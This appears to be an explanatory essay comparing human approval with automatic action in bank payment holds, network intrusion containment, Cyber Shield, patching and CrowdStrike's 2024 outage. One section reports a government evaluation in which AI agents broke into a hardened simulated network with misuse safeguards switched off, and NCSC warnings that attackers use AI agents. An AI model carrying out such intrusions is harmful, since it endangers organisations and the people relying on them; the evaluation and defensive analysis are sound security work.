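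Banks refunded victims 65 percent of the value of their scam losses after the change, up from 54 percent. According to the separate technical report by Frontier Economics, the share rose from 16 to 35 percent at firms outside the old voluntary scheme, and from 64 to 73 percent at its former members. The PSR's own figure is higher, at 88 percent of losses, or £316 million in refunds up to March 2026, but it leaves out claims that banks consider outside the rule (PSR, 2026).

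Frontier Economics found no evidence for the common objection that refunds make people careless, and banks rejected only about 3 percent of claims because the customer had been too careless. However, only 24 percent of consumers knew about the refund rule in early 2025, and it could not have made the rest careless. The objection will be easier to test once more people know about the rule.

Some scams may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule.

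The rule's financial costs and benefits are close. Frontier Economics subtracts £44 million to £56 million a year in extra costs for banks from the £73 million fall, which leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. If late-reported scams fell at the same rate, the gain rises by £18 million. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, the gain shrinks by £39 million. With both adjustments, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics believes the true benefit is larger, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, and the sums also leave out victims' distress, but neither effect is quantified.

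All of this concerns refunds and the controls banks adopted because of them. The evaluation didn't measure the effect of the four-day delay separately.

### What honest payers lose

When the government proposed the delay, the independent Regulatory Policy Committee's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) reviewed the government's estimate of the costs and benefits. The committee was satisfied that the revised estimate included more discussion of the risk to legitimate payments, but thought the government could have discussed alternatives to three extra days. Most conversations with a customer take less than an hour, so much of the delay is presumably for reaching customers who don't answer the phone and waiting for other banks.

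A bank that delays a payment must cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay. If a held transfer makes a customer late with a credit card bill, the bank pays the late fee. But if the customer planned to invest £10,000 and the price rises 5 percent during the hold, the bank doesn't have to make up the £500 gain the customer missed. The bank therefore bears only part of the cost of a false alarm, much like a card issuer that wrongly declines a purchase.

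The Financial Ombudsman Service, which hears complaints against banks, has generally accepted that some honest customers will suffer from fraud checks. In *DRN-5811417*, a Barclays customer, Mr W, complained about the bank's checks on his payments. The ombudsman agreed that Mr W and his payments were genuine and sympathised with him over the inconvenience and loss, but did not find the checks excessive.

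Crypto companies complain the most. Another article in Payment Expert (2026) reports a survey by their trade group, the UK Cryptoasset Business Council, which found that British banks block or delay about 40 percent of crypto transactions. One exchange reported nearly £1 billion of declined payments in a year, and an estimated 35 percent of affected customers had changed banks. The trade group has an interest in reporting high numbers, and its 40 percent includes payments that were only delayed. The refund rule can't be the whole explanation, because it excludes payments to crypto exchanges. Banks may simply consider these payments risky, and the growth in crypto scams gives them some reason to.

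Frontier Economics found more friction for risky payments but little sign of wider harm, and the use of Faster Payments kept growing. This is weak evidence against harm, because banks interfere with so few payments that even serious harm to the customers affected would barely change the overall figures.

Banks probably have better evidence. The FCA expects them to record how long each delay lasts and whether the payment finally went through, which is most of the data needed for a table like the one for card payments. Nobody seems to have published the totals. Suppose one held payment in ten is an £800 scam and staff always talk the victim out of it. The delays then do more good than harm if they cost the nine honest customers less than about £90 each on average. Waiting a day to pay a builder probably costs most people less than that, but losing a house purchase could cost someone far more.

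### A deadline that lawmakers can move

The technology is much the same in the EU and Britain, and banks in both can move money in seconds. But an EU bank has ten seconds for an instant transfer, while a British bank with good reason to suspect a scam has up to four business days to speak to the customer. The British limit is roughly 35,000 times as long, mostly because of legislation.

A single bank would find it hard to slow payments, because customers could move to a faster one. A law that lets all banks delay payments reduces that risk, much as a trading pause works better when every exchange stops together. It can't remove the risk, since a scammer can still direct the victim to a foreign account or a crypto exchange. Most honest payers, unlike a trader who misses a price, still get what they wanted when their money arrives a day late.

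To restore time for review, the EU could let banks hold the few payments that look most like scams, as Britain does, and keep the ten-second rule for the rest. In November 2025, EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement on a new payments law that would make banks refund victims of some scams in which the caller impersonates the bank. Banks that have to pay such refunds will have more reason to ask for time to phone the customer.

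## Defending computer networks against intrusion

British law gives banks up to four business days to question a suspicious payment, but no law can slow down an intruder in a company's network. The damage grows until the company cuts off the machines and accounts the intruder is using, which security software can do in seconds. The software can also cut off an innocent employee, or a server that customers depend on, so the company has to decide which disconnections a person should approve first.

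### Slammer: doubling every 8.5 seconds

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The Slammer worm started spreading just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute.

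At that rate, one infected machine becomes about 130 after one minute, 18,000 after two and 2.4 million after three. Slammer never came near the last figure, which is an upper bound. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and believe the true number was higher. Unhindered doubling would have passed the observed count after about 2 minutes and 18 seconds.

Slammer tried addresses at random, so its growth slowed as more of its attempts went to machines it had already infected. Growth also slowed because the worm overloaded the networks it was using. The whole worm fitted into a single message and didn't wait for replies, so each infected machine sent copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. After about three minutes, the copies were competing for bandwidth and some networks had failed. Slammer still infected more than 90 percent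 of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for an answer from each machine it tried to infect, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes. If a defender had spent 15 minutes deciding what to do, Code Red would have grown by about a third, while the Slammer worm would have infected nearly every vulnerable machine.

People responded to the Slammer worm quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the type of traffic it used. This relieved the congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost all the vulnerable machines were already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

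A simple pre-set limit on how many new addresses a computer can contact each second could have helped contain the Slammer worm. An office computer rarely needs to contact 100 new addresses in a second, and at Slammer's average rate an infected machine would have reached that limit in 25 milliseconds. Such a limit protects other computers from one that is already infected, so it works best if most networks have one.

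The defenders were also lucky that Slammer used a channel few important services needed, so they could block it with little disruption. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) warns that if the worm had spread through the channel that carries web pages, blocking that traffic might have done more harm than the worm. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of action and led to cancelled flights.

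### From the first machine to the second

A person or an AI agent directs most of the intrusions that worry companies today. The intruder gets into one machine or account, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw the company hasn't fixed. That machine or account is often of little value, so the intruder looks for wider permissions and moves to other machines. The damage usually comes later, when the intruder copies confidential files, or encrypts them and demands a ransom.

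The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Criminal intrusions in 2025 had an average breakout time of 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds (CrowdStrike, 2026). The company describes the average as 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year.

CrowdStrike sells software that detects and contains intruders, so it benefits if customers believe that people are too slow. That doesn't make its figure wrong, but an intruder who never leaves the first machine has no breakout time, so the average leaves out attacks that failed early. It also leaves out intruders working for governments, who may prefer to move slowly and stay hidden. If a few intruders take many hours, the average can also be well above the typical time.

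A defender may have less or more time to respond than the breakout time. Breakout time is measured from when the intruder gets in, and the first alarm may come much later. If it comes after ten minutes, the average intruder will reach a second machine 19 minutes later. Intruders also don't always need to reach a second machine. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access. On the other hand, an intruder who has just reached a second machine may need hours to find anything worth stealing, so a late response can still prevent most of the loss.

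### An AI agent overnight

CrowdStrike's 29-minute figure describes attacks in 2025. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates AI models, ran a detailed test of AI agents in 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI models had to take control of the part that held the company's research.

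GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three, never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026).

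These times can't be compared directly with breakout time, because they cover the whole attack on an unusually well-protected network. They suggest that when defences are good, a person has plenty of time to react to an agent's attack, provided somebody is at work. An agent that started at 6 p.m. and took the median time would finish at 9:24 the next morning, about when a small company's security staff might be reading their first alerts of the day.

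The test network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team and no AI responding to alarms. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test shows that the models could find a route through a well-protected network, but not that they could have done so while someone was trying to stop them.

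### Cutting off machines, accounts and traffic

Containment means limiting what an intruder can reach, usually before anyone knows exactly what happened. Security software can do it automatically in three main ways.

The software can isolate a machine by blocking all its connections except the one to the security team. The machine keeps running, so staff can examine it remotely and reconnect it if the alarm was false. The software can also disable an account that an intruder seems to be using. It then has to end any open sessions, because someone who has already signed in may otherwise stay signed in. It can also block traffic to a particular address or of a particular kind, as administrators did against Slammer.

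Each of these actions is technically easy to reverse. Staff can reconnect a laptop or unlock an account with a click, but they cannot undo the disruption in the meantime, such as a hospital's doctors being unable to open patients' records for 20 minutes.

The policy paper *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that energy systems and similar networks, where computers control machinery, need automatic containment because even seconds of disruption can cause power cuts and safety hazards. However, automatic containment could also cause a power cut if it isolated a healthy controller by mistake. The paper adds that most regulations assume a person observes an incident, weighs the options and authorises a response. If a company lets software act first, it may therefore be unclear who is liable for a mistake.

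### Isolate first or ask first

Suppose security software flags a computer, and an analyst needs 15 minutes to find out whether the alarm is real. The same review is an approval step if the company leaves the computer connected in the meantime, and supervision with a veto if the company isolates the computer at once and lets the analyst release it.

Say that an intruder who reaches other machines costs the company an extra $200,000. If intruders are equally likely to move on in any given minute, and take 29 minutes on average, about 40 percent of them will have moved within 15 minutes. Isolating a computer that really has an intruder on it therefore saves about $80,000 on average. If p is the chance that the alarm is real and F is the cost of isolating an innocent computer for 15 minutes, the company should isolate first when

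p × $80,000 > (1 − p) × F

Wrongly isolating an employee's laptop might cost $20 in lost work. Isolating it before a person checks the alarm then pays if more than about one alarm in 4,000 is real. If the computer runs an online shop that takes $40,000 an hour, wrongly isolating it costs $10,000, and isolating it first pays only if more than about one alarm in nine is real. The software therefore needs much better evidence to take the shop offline, even though the intruder is just as fast.

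If the alarm comes at night and the analyst won't see it for eight hours, almost every real intruder will have moved on to other machines by then. Isolating the laptop therefore makes even more sense, especially as its owner is asleep. But isolating the shop because of a false alarm could cost $320,000 in lost sales, at the same rate of business, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a real intruder is above about 62 percent. Automatic containment of important systems is therefore easier to justify when someone is available to correct it quickly. A company that installs it to send its night staff home may lose the people who keep it safe by correcting its mistakes.

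The example treats each alarm separately, but a faulty rule can flag every laptop in a company at once. Reviewing 5,000 laptops at 15 minutes each would take 1,250 hours, and most employees would wait much longer than 15 minutes. One precaution is to let the software isolate, say, 50 machines an hour before it needs human approval. But a worm as fast as Slammer would pass 50 machines in about 48 seconds, so the cap would stop the software during the kind of attack that people are too slow to handle. A company could set separate caps for different alarms, with no cap for a machine that is sending thousands of messages a second.

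### Britain's Cyber Shield

Some vendors and officials think that defenders must hand over much more than this. The TechRadar opinion piece *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* argues that companies need AI agents to find and fix weaknesses before attackers' agents exploit them. If an attacker can test every part of a network at once, a person who checks the parts one at a time will fall further behind, however skilled they are.

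GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In May 2026, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced a blueprint for national defence with AI agents working at "machine speed". Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that GCHQ wants it operational within five years.

The NCSC published more details of the plan, called Cyber Shield, in July. "Red" agents would probe a network for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend it. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) lists what the NCSC believes it will need: agents that scan important British networks, find and repair flaws, warn one another about attacks across organisations, and support rapid national measures, such as blocking an internet address known to be malicious. The agents would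 have to be reliable enough to change working systems, and they would need secure ways to cooperate.

The agents would work within limits set in advance by a system's owner, the government or a regulator. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* says that owners would authorise the agents to make changes in real time. An owner would therefore approve a category of actions once, rather than each action.

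Much of this doesn't exist yet. According to The Record, some automatic scanning of British networks already takes place, but fully autonomous repair of flaws does not, and the NCSC accepts that parts of the plan need significant research. One security professional quoted by Computer Weekly doubted that defence would work at machine speed in practice while so many organisations depend on old equipment and slow patching. Another asked what would happen to the flaws the scans found, since finding them helps only if someone fixes them.

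### Chismon's objection

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026) starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's software gets a clear signal of success, because it either breaks in or doesn't. An AI agent can try something, see that it failed and try something else. Defensive work often lacks this signal. If an agent blocks some traffic and nothing bad happens, it may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one.

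Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails has usually lost only a few minutes, while a defender acts on the live systems the company depends on. A change to a firewall, which controls the traffic in and out of a network, can stop part of the business from working. Chismon points out that some board members would see little difference between an attacker taking down the company's systems and a botched defence doing the same, except that the board can reprimand the defenders. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

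The post suggests judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table explains each term in plain words and applies it to two kinds of containment.

| Criterion | Question | Isolating one laptop | Blocking a type of traffic everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people and systems does the action affect? | One employee | The whole company |
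| Impact | How badly could it disrupt them? | One person stops work for a while | Anything from no effect to a halt in sales |
| Criticality | How important are the systems? | Usually not very | Some may be essential |
| Predictability | How well does the company know what will happen? | Very well | Poorly, if old programs use the same traffic |
| Reversibility | How fully and quickly can staff undo it? | One click, with little work lost | Staff can remove the block, but not recover lost orders |

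A company could let software act alone when all five answers are reassuring, and otherwise ask a person. By this test, isolating an ordinary laptop is a good candidate for automation, which agrees with the worked example. But the example leaves out predictability. It assumes the company knows what an outage would cost, which it may not for an old server that nobody has documented.

Chismon's argument is convincing for repairs and changes to important systems, but it seems too broad if it means a person must approve the isolation of every laptop. Someone can be responsible for an action without approving it at the time. Brokers' senior managers are responsible for automatic limits on orders they never see, and a security chief could be responsible for a containment rule in the same way. An analyst who has to approve hundreds of isolations a day may also start clicking through the requests,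 like the trader at Citigroup.

Chismon's position conflicts with Cyber Shield less than it appears to, because Cyber Shield is a plan for the next several years and Chismon describes what defenders can rely on now. He recommends starting with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. He also says that making autonomous defensive actions safe is an unsolved problem, so Cyber Shield's success depends on research that has yet to be done.

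### Were attacks ever slow?

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks the discussion of machine speed misses the point. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, written as MalwareTech (2026), he observes that attacks have been automated for decades. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. An empty web server connected to the internet today would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated attack attempts a day.

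Hutchins adds that generative AI is one of the slowest kinds of automation. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting. The AISI test supports this, since the AI agents took hours, compared with minutes for Slammer. Hutchins thinks companies should focus on preventing intrusions, which doesn't require AI, instead of trying to react faster.

The history of worms supports Hutchins's view. About six months before Slammer appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. The patch for WannaCry's flaw came out about two months before that worm. An administrator who spent an afternoon testing and installing the Slammer patch during those six months would not have had to react within seconds. As with the server that Knight Capital missed, the time pressure was extreme only because people had not fixed the problem when they had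 time.

Apart from the difference in speed, an AI agent can look for another way in when one is blocked, whereas Slammer could only infect machines with one particular flaw. The models in AISI's test designed experiments and built their own tools to get past obstacles, and they broke into a network that followed many of the practices security experts recommend. Good prevention helped greatly by making the attack take 15 hours, but a person or an automated system still had to notice it and respond in that time.

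Hutchins also wrote that most attackers had not yet adopted generative AI. That was in early September, and the picture has changed since then.

### What the NCSC said in November and December

In July, the NCSC had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack carry out every stage of a real-world intrusion, according to SecurityWeek. By 24 November, it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software originally made for testing a company's own defences, which lets AI agents run parts of an attack. These agents were faster and more thorough than people working without the software, and they cost little to run.

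The same post supports Hutchins's main point. The agents exploited known weaknesses, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be quieter. Noise also helps automatic containment, because an alarm is more likely to be real when the signal is clearer.

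On 1 December, the day AISI published its test, the NCSC described a major step change in AI's ability to attack. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those without basic protections. It expects freely downloadable models to reach a similar level during 2027. Attackers could then run such a model on their own computers, where no AI company could block them.

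The NCSC's assessment of the threat changed a good deal in five months, but its advice changed less. Its priorities in December were to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, to replace old ones that nobody can patch or monitor, and to strengthen sign-ins and backups. It did not list handing containment to AI agents as a priority, but it did ask organisations whether they could isolate and recover a system exposed to the internet, and it wanted them to install patches within hours instead of days.

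### The contest over patches

Patching is separate from containment and usually slower. Once a software maker releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so each owner has to install it before an attacker reaches their machine. Owners are racing attackers rather than other owners, and a late patch still protects any machine that hasn't been attacked yet.

According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), researchers auditing PHP with AI models from OpenAI and Google found two critical flaws in the programming language, and its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. An estimated 70 percent of websites use PHP. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before the owners of millions of websites installed the fixes.

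TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This containment came before any known intrusion, and people had time to decide on it. The organisations accepted a short, certain disruption to avoid an uncertain and possibly much larger loss. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

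The outcome is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that defenders won because they were fast. Attackers may have found the flaws harder to use than people feared, or they may have got into some sites unnoticed. Similarly, but more broadly, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the same period software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, while experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported more attacks using AI. Both reports can be true, because an attacker can use AI to guess passwords or find forgotten accounts without exploiting any newly discovered flaw.

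Companies have many patches to review, as well as little time to review them. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. A company that spent 15 minutes reviewing each fix would need more than 250 hours. Companies avoid most of that work by testing one combined update, often on a few machines first, but this makes it harder to tell which change is responsible when something breaks.

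A few hours is enough for a short test of a security patch, but not for a long one. As in the first section, the company has to weigh two kinds of loss. Each hour of testing gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw, while skipping the test risks installing a bad patch. For a flaw that attackers are already using, a short test on a handful of machines is probably the best compromise. Installing an update on every machine at once fixes the flaw sooner, but if the update is faulty, every machine fails together, as millions did after CrowdStrike's faulty security update on 19 July 2024.

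## CrowdStrike's faulty security update, 19 July 2024

Just after midnight in New York on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers an update meant to help its software recognise a new method of attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, causing airlines to cancel flights and hospitals to postpone operations. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, and people had to repair them by hand.

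### Two routes to the same computer

CrowdStrike's customers install its security program, called a sensor, on each computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor.

New versions of the sensor itself went out slowly. CrowdStrike tested each version, ran it on its own computers, gave it to customers who had volunteered as early adopters, and only then released it to everyone. Customers could stay one or two versions behind.

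The other route carried small files that specified what suspicious behaviour the existing sensor should look for. CrowdStrike sent these to all customers at once, so even a company that ran an older sensor as a precaution received every new file immediately. In testimony published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said the company released 10 to 12 of them a day.

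CrowdStrike released the files without the staged rollout it used for code, mainly for speed. Meyers told Congress that threats sometimes change "minute by minute", and an intruder can move to a second machine in less than half an hour. CrowdStrike also classed the files as data, although data can crash a program that doesn't handle it properly.

The update of 19 July doesn't seem to have been urgent. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), it targeted the malicious use of named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. Common tools for controlling hacked computers had begun using them in a new way. The preliminary review describes the purpose more modestly, as gathering information about possible new techniques. CrowdStrike had last added rules of this type in April, 12 weeks earlier, so delaying the update by another hour would probably have done little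 harm. But CrowdStrike sent all these files by the fast route, whether they were urgent or not.

### The twenty-first value

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version released in February 2024 that added detection of attacks through named pipes. The feature's definition listed 21 values that a detection rule could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

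Nobody noticed the missing 21st value because every early rule had a wildcard in that place. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to read the value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases used wildcards there, and so did the four rules it sent to customers in March and April.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent two more rules, one of which required the sensor to test the 21st value against a specific criterion. A program called the Content Validator had checked both rules against the definition beforehand. Because the definition listed 21 values, the program passed the faulty rule.

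The sensor then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, so it read whatever came after the list in the computer's memory. A bounds check, which compares the requested position with the length of the list, would have prevented this. Bounds checks are among the simplest pre-set limits a programmer can write, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

The error crashed the whole computer because this part of the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An error in an ordinary program would have closed only that program. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that code in the kernel can't fail and restart as a normal application can. The sensor also loads early in start-up, to catch malicious software that starts before other programs. When an affected computer restarted, it loaded the same file and often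 crashed again.

Microsoft recommends keeping only a small part of a security product in the kernel and reading update files in an ordinary program. Meyers defended kernel access because it lets the sensor see everything on the computer and stops intruders from switching the sensor off. The two positions are compatible, since a company could monitor from the kernel and read update files outside it.

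### Why withdrawing the update was not enough

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. It did not affect Macs, Linux machines or computers that were offline during those 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. The disruption was widespread despite this small share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

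Withdrawing the faulty file protected computers that had not yet downloaded it. Some of the others stayed on long enough after a restart to download the corrected version. For those that kept crashing, CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) pointed customers to a manual workaround. Someone, usually sitting at the computer, had to restart it, delete the file and restart it again. A congressman from Mississippi said that in rural areas it could take days for the right technician to arrive.

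CrowdStrike later provided a USB drive that deleted the file automatically, and then a method that didn't need anyone at the machine. By 29 July, the number of sensors online was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation. PYMNTS's *Trending* reports that companies spent millions of hours of labour on the problem. That is plausible, since 15 minutes for each of 8.5 million machines comes to 2.1 million hours.

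PYMNTS also counts 3,000 cancelled flights and 11,800 delayed ones. Those figures apparently cover only the start of the disruption, because Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. IBM's *Recent CrowdStrike outage* quotes a health care provider that cancelled all non-urgent surgery, procedures and visits for the day. Some emergency call centres had trouble answering 911 calls.

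The best-known estimate of the cost is $5.4 billion, from *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) by Parametrix, which models such losses and sells insurance services. The estimate covers the 500 largest American companies except Microsoft. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks the losses down by industry, including $1.94 billion for health care, $1.15 billion for finance and $0.86 billion for air travel. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) puts the average loss at $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. That average fits the total only if it covers just the 120 or so companies that the outage affected.

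The $5.4 billion is a modelled estimate that includes only lost revenue and extra expenses. It leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and most of the world outside the United States, so the full cost was probably higher. Parametrix expected insurers to pay between $540 million and $1.08 billion of the $5.4 billion. Fortune (2024) reports similar estimates of insured losses from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ($300 million to $1 billion) and the risk analytics firm CyberCube ($400 million to $1.5 billion). The companies whose computers crashed therefore bore most of the loss.

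### Releasing to a few machines first

CrowdStrike now releases detection files in stages. Each file runs on the company's own computers first, then on machines that customers have enrolled as early adopters, and then on everyone else's. After each stage, CrowdStrike waits and collects data on crashes, slow performance and false alarms before it widens the release or withdraws the file. Customers can hold back their most important machines for longer, or refuse the files altogether. Meyers said CrowdStrike can't override that choice, even in an emergency.

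CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* describes the staged release as automated and says the sensor can now detect repeated crashes and put itself into a safe mode without human help. VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity* says customers can also "pin" content, which presumably means staying on a version they trust.

CrowdStrike already used staged release for the sensor, and its rival Symantec had adopted it after a faulty update crashed customers' computers in 2007. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat at the hearing, said Symantec had also added automatic rollback and moved code out of the kernel. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes a September 2024 meeting where security companies discussed common practices for safe updates.

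A rough calculation shows how much staging could save. Suppose CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited an hour, and that each crashed machine takes 15 minutes to repair and costs its owner $600 in all. The $600 figure is invented, but it gives a total close to Parametrix's.

| | Everyone at once | 1 percent first |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed machines | 8.5 million | 85,000 |
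| Repair time | 2.1 million hours | 21,250 hours |
| Total loss | $5.1 billion | $51 million |

Staging would have saved about $5 billion that day, but it also delays every good update. At 11 files a day, CrowdStrike would have sent about 40,000 in ten years, with one known disaster on this scale, so the saving averages about $126,000 per file. If a serious intrusion costs $200,000, as in the previous section's example, delaying each file by an hour is worthwhile unless the average file would have stopped more than about 0.6 serious intrusions in that hour.

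Over a year, that would be about 2,500 intrusions. Fortune put CrowdStrike's customers at nearly 24,000, so more than one in ten would have to suffer a serious intrusion every year because of the hour's delay. That seems very unlikely, so the delay looks worthwhile for routine files. The disaster rate is the least reliable number because it rests on a single event. But even if such disasters were ten times rarer, the delay would have to let in about 250 serious intrusions a year before it did more harm than it prevented.

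During an attack, an hour-long trial may no longer be worthwhile. If intruders were breaking into five customers an hour by a method the new file would block, the trial would cost about $1 million, eight times the expected saving. A five-minute trial would cost about $83,000 and still be worthwhile. Five minutes would probably have been long enough to reveal the fault in July, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant activity. Even a five-minute delay might be too long against a worm as fast as Slammer.

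The trial also needs an automatic check at the end. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the July file, so if the wider release had started after an hour without a check, the file would have reached everyone 18 minutes before the withdrawal. The software has to stop the release unless the first machines report that they are working, and it has to treat a missing report as a sign of failure, because a crashed computer can't send one.

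### Can staging replace human approval?

For a fault like this one, staged release is probably better than an approval step. A person who compared the new rule with the definition would have found 21 values in both and approved it, as the validator did. A trial on real machines can reveal a problem that nobody foresaw. When a member of Congress asked whether a person or an AI had decided to release the update, Meyers said that AI wasn't responsible and that the release was part of a standard process. He didn't name anyone who had approved it. With about 4,000 such files a year, a person asked to approve each one would soon have approved them by habit.

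But staging only catches faults that appear during the trial. The rules CrowdStrike sent in March and April would have passed any trial, because they never used the missing value. Knight's gradual rollout failed to expose its fault for much the same reason. A trial also gives little evidence of whether a detection rule works, because computers run normally even when a rule misses every intruder. Someone still has to test each rule against real attack methods.

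Staged release also means that the customers who get an update first take the risk for the others. A company can limit its own risk by enrolling a few spare laptops as early adopters and leaving hospital servers or check-in desks for a later stage. But if every customer waited, the first real test would be the general release. People must still make decisions such as which machines go first and when a threat is urgent enough to shorten the trial. They can make most of these decisions in advance, without delaying each file.

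### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of technology failures raised the question of whether organisations were now installing security fixes too quickly. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the explanations given for each failure.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation given |
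|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | E-mail and other office services | A failure during a server upgrade, linked to a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Communications, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, music and support services | An internal update |
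| 17 November | Marriott | Customer sign-ins | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Routine maintenance, or security patching |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. In a separate incident, someone broke into an unclassified CIA system.

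Only the NSA's outage has been explicitly linked to flaws found by AI. The agency said its network had gone down during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after October's PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". Both statements can be true if staff installed the patches during the maintenance. But neither shows that haste caused the outage, since a patch can fail even after careful testing.

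Microsoft said its outage was not caused by AI or AI agents. It had begun installing the defective network fix over the summer, months before the PHP alert, so the rush to patch PHP can't have prompted it. Microsoft didn't say what the fix was for, so an earlier AI discovery could have prompted it. Like CrowdStrike's missing value, the defect went unnoticed until something else changed.

Grantham-Philips and colleagues say the race to patch flaws found by AI may cause new glitches. The concern is reasonable, but the main evidence for it in these outages is Clayton's remark. They also cite a Google report that attackers now use AI to study patches, which makes it riskier to release patches in stages over a long period than to do the same with detection files. But patching and restarting a few machines first would catch the kind of failure Clayton described, and might take less than an hour.

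## Health insurance claims and AI-written software: decisions without a race

Many approvals in health insurance and software development now take seconds, even though a person could spend an hour on the decision without the firm losing out to a faster rival. A health insurer usually has days to decide whether to pay for a treatment, and a software company can normally add a feature tomorrow instead of today. This suggests that the need for speed is not the main reason firms stop relying on careful human judgement.

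### How an insurer reviews a claim

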